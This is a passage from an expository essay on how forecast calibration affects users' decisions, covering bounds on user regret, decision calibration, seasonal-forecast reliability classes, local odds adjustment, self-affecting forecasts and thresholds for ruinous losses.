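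Full reliability guarantees more, since no user can then gain by reinterpreting the forecasts. If the forecasts are nearly reliable, the possible gain is small. Hu and Wu show that this gain is at most twice the ECE when payoffs range from 0 to 1. The faulty record has an ECE of 0.15, so with L = 10 the limit is 3 per day, or 300 over the record. No builder with a single yes-or-no choice would lose more than 100, so the ECE can greatly overstate the harm. The worst-affected user loses at least the average squared calibration error, which is Murphy's reliability penalty. Roth and Shi (2024) note in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* that one can always construct a user who loses exactly that amount.

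Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose decision calibration, which applies to a stated set of users. For each of them, the average loss calculated from the forecasts must equal the loss that actually follows, both under the user's own decision rule and under the rules of the others in the set. This has two consequences:

- No user in the set would do better by adopting another member's rule.
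- Every user can predict their average loss before the outcomes are known.

The builder with C = 3 shows why the second guarantee matters. Based on the forecasts, this builder expects to pay 150 for protection and lose 50 to rain on the unprotected days, a total of 200. The actual total is 250, a quarter more than budgeted, even though the choices were right.

With more than two categories, how much reliability a forecast needs depends on who uses it. Zhao and colleagues prove that top-category reliability is exactly what people need if they must either name the outcome or accept a fixed penalty for saying "I don't know". Category-by-category reliability is enough for people whose decisions concern one category at a time, but only full-vector reliability is enough for everyone.

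In an earlier example, the reliability diagrams were perfect for all three categories, but when the forecast was 20% below, 20% near and 60% above normal, the true frequencies were 0%, 40% and 60%. Suppose a farmer given this forecast must choose between a crop that loses 10 in a near-normal season and one that loses 12 in a below-normal season. The forecast implies expected losses of 2 and 2.4, so the farmer plants the first crop. Its true expected loss is 4, while the second crop's is 0.

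Because full-vector reliability needs so much data, Zhao and colleagues limit the number of actions each user can choose from. The data their correction needs then grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and categories. On photographs of skin lesions and everyday objects, the correction improved decisions and estimated losses more accurately than existing recalibration methods.

Even for yes-or-no events, a finite record cannot directly test whether some user would regret trusting the forecasts. If every forecast is slightly different, someone who knows the outcomes could replace each forecast with 0% or 100% to match what happened and appear to have had a better strategy, even if the forecasts were perfectly reliable. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem persists however long the record is.

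Bairaktari and colleagues propose that users round forecasts before acting on them. In a simple version, the number of bins is roughly the cube root of the number of cases, or about ten for 1,000 forecasts. If users act on the rounded values, they can lose at most twice the ECE measured in those bins. Bairaktari and colleagues also introduce a new measure with softer bin edges that needs less data. Someone with 1,000 past cases has little reason to treat 31% and 34% differently.

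### Five classes of seasonal forecast

Farmers and aid agencies seldom see a Murphy curve, and a simpler label might help them. In *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) sorted ECMWF's seasonal forecasts into five reliability classes. They reran the forecast system introduced in 2011 for the years 1981–2010 and checked its forecasts that temperature or rainfall would fall in the highest or lowest third in each of 21 land regions. For each case, they fitted a straight line to the reliability diagram and estimated a 75% range for its slope by resampling.

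| Class | Slope of the line | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, perfect | Range includes 1 and lies wholly in the area of positive skill | Warm December–February in the Sahel |
| 4, still very useful | Whole range is at least 0.5 but does not include 1 | Wet June–August in East Africa |
| 3, marginally useful | Clearly positive, but not in class 4 or 5 | Dry December–February in West Africa |
| 2, not useful | Could be zero | Dry June–August in southern Europe |
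| 1, dangerously useless | Negative | Dry June–August in northern Europe |

Temperature forecasts were most often in class 4, with one case in class 2 and none in class 1. Rainfall forecasts were most often in class 3, followed by class 5.

Users can take the forecast probabilities at face value only in class 5. The fitted line passes through the base rate of one third, so with a slope of 0.5, an event forecast at 60% happens about 47% of the time. Someone who acts when the probability is above 50% would act wrongly on this "very useful" forecast unless they corrected it first. With a slope of 0.2, the event happens only 39% of the time.

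Class 2 forecasts are harmless if they always stay close to one third, but they will mislead people if they often reach 60% and the event still happens a third of the time. Users need the histogram of forecasts to tell which is the case. In class 1, the base rate is the safer guide, and reversing the forecasts would be risky because chance could have produced the negative slope.

The classes are based on limited evidence. A 75% range leaves a 12.5% chance on each side, so a forecast with no information would look "marginally useful" about one time in eight. Weisheimer and Palmer also warn that 30 years of data is too little to assume that a statistical correction will work in future seasons.

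*Land-surface initialisation improves seasonal climate prediction skill for maize yield forecast* applies the labels to maize forecasts and rates some forecasts of poor harvests as marginally useful. Neural networks have the same problem. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, the reliability curves for temperature lie close to the no-skill line, whose slope of 0.5 is the lower limit of class 4.

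*Barriers and enablers to the use of seasonal climate forecasts amongst organisations* reports that European organisations named low perceived reliability as the main obstacle to using seasonal forecasts. They considered the forecasts but did not feed them into automated systems.

### Taking a probability at face value

Richardson recommends that forecasters issue calibrated probabilities so that users can put the stated number directly into the cost-loss rule. This is good advice for users who know nothing beyond the forecast and whose cases resemble those in the test, but many users have other information or different cases.

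A forecast that is reliable on average across a continent can still be unreliable in a particular valley. The Met Office suggests that users read approximate corrections off its reliability diagrams, but a correction averaged over North America may not suit Florida. Zhao and colleagues likewise caution that their guarantee applies to average losses over a population, not to individual decisions.

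A decision needs much less than full reliability. A user with a threshold of 10% who receives a forecast of 30% only needs the true frequency to be above 10%, and can check this with a short local record. Among 40 independent forecasts of 30%, eight or more events would occur about 94% of the time if the forecasts were right, but only 4% of the time if the true frequency were 10%. If the threshold were 25%, an equally convincing check would take more than 800 forecasts. Users can therefore tolerate considerable doubt about whether their cases match the test, as long as the forecast is far from their threshold.

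### Better local information

Suppose a fruit grower whose threshold for acting is a 5% chance of frost receives a reliable forecast of 3%. The orchard lies in a hollow, and the evening is calm and clear. A reliable 3% forecast is correct only on average across all the cases that receive it, so a better probability may be available for this orchard.

The grower can keep the forecast as a starting point and adjust its odds. If, on past days with similar forecasts, calm, clear evenings were twice as common before frost as before frost-free nights, then a calm, clear evening doubles the odds. The probability rises to about 5.8%, so protection is now worth the cost. The comparison has to be limited to days with similar forecasts because, if the forecasting model already takes wind and cloud into account, a ratio calculated from all days would count the same information twice.

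Combining several forecasts carries a similar risk. Some of the European organisations cross-checked seasonal forecasts from different sources to reduce uncertainty, but agreement is weak evidence if the sources share data and methods. Users who adjust forecasts should record both the original and adjusted probabilities and score them later, because confidence in local knowledge doesn't show that it improves the forecasts.

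### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of a traffic jam can make the jam less likely by keeping drivers at home, whereas covering concrete because of a rain forecast does not affect the rain. Suppose that when the published forecast of a jam is p, a jam happens with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. Jams then happen 32% of the time after a forecast of 80%, and 68% of the time after a forecast of 20%. The only reliable forecast is 50%, because jams then happen 50% of the time.

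An individual driver can use that 50% directly, because one car doesn't affect whether a jam forms. A road authority deciding whether to open an extra lane needs two conditional forecasts, because its decision can change the probability of a jam. These are the probability with the lane open, q₁, and with it closed, q₀. The authority should open the lane if (q₀ − q₁)L exceeds C. Each time, it will observe the outcome only of the option it chose.

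Hu and Wu offer a partial reply with a method that, like Foster and Vohra's, chooses forecasts partly at random. Even against an opponent, the average amount that any user could gain by reinterpreting the forecasts shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. But this result compares different uses of the same forecasts with the outcomes held fixed. Different forecasts or actions might have produced better outcomes, so the objection still applies to anyone who can change the event.

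### Several options and ruinous losses

A choice among several actions has several thresholds, and a calibration error can do harm at each one. The builder with C = 3 made the right choices with the faulty record. If the builder can also use a tarpaulin that costs 1 and prevents 60% of the damage, the tarpaulin is the best option for probabilities between about 17% and 50%. Both true frequencies, 20% and 40%, fall in this range, but both forecasts fall outside it. The builder therefore uses no protection on half of the days and full protection on the other half, and pays 250 instead of 220.

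The cost-loss rule extends easily to more than two actions, since the user can calculate the expected loss of each action and choose the action with the lowest. Decision calibration for a limited number of actions is designed for this situation. Users with many options need more reliable forecasts than users with two.

For very large losses, the average expense is the wrong thing to minimize, because a builder bankrupted by one storm cannot benefit from a low average over many storms. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. Suppose the builder has 12 and that each halving of this wealth is equally bad. With C = 3 and L = 10, the threshold then falls from 30% to 16%. The error in the 10% forecasts did this builder no harm before, but it matters now because the true frequency, 20%, is above the new threshold.

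CAWCR suggests that forecasters may be justified in deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when missing it is costly. That can work for a yes-or-no warning to a single user. With a probability forecast, it is better to leave the probability unchanged and lower the threshold for acting, because an inflated probability would mislead users with different costs.

Lower thresholds are a problem because few records are long enough to show whether such small probabilities are reliable. If a loss is a thousand times the cost of preventing it, for example, the threshold is 0.1%. Users can still check whether their choice would change within the plausible range of probabilities. Protection is worth its cost if the estimates run from 0.3% to 1%, since all of them are above the threshold. If they run from 0.03% to 0.3%, they fall on both sides of it, and the user has to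 decide how much to spend on safety without a tested probability.
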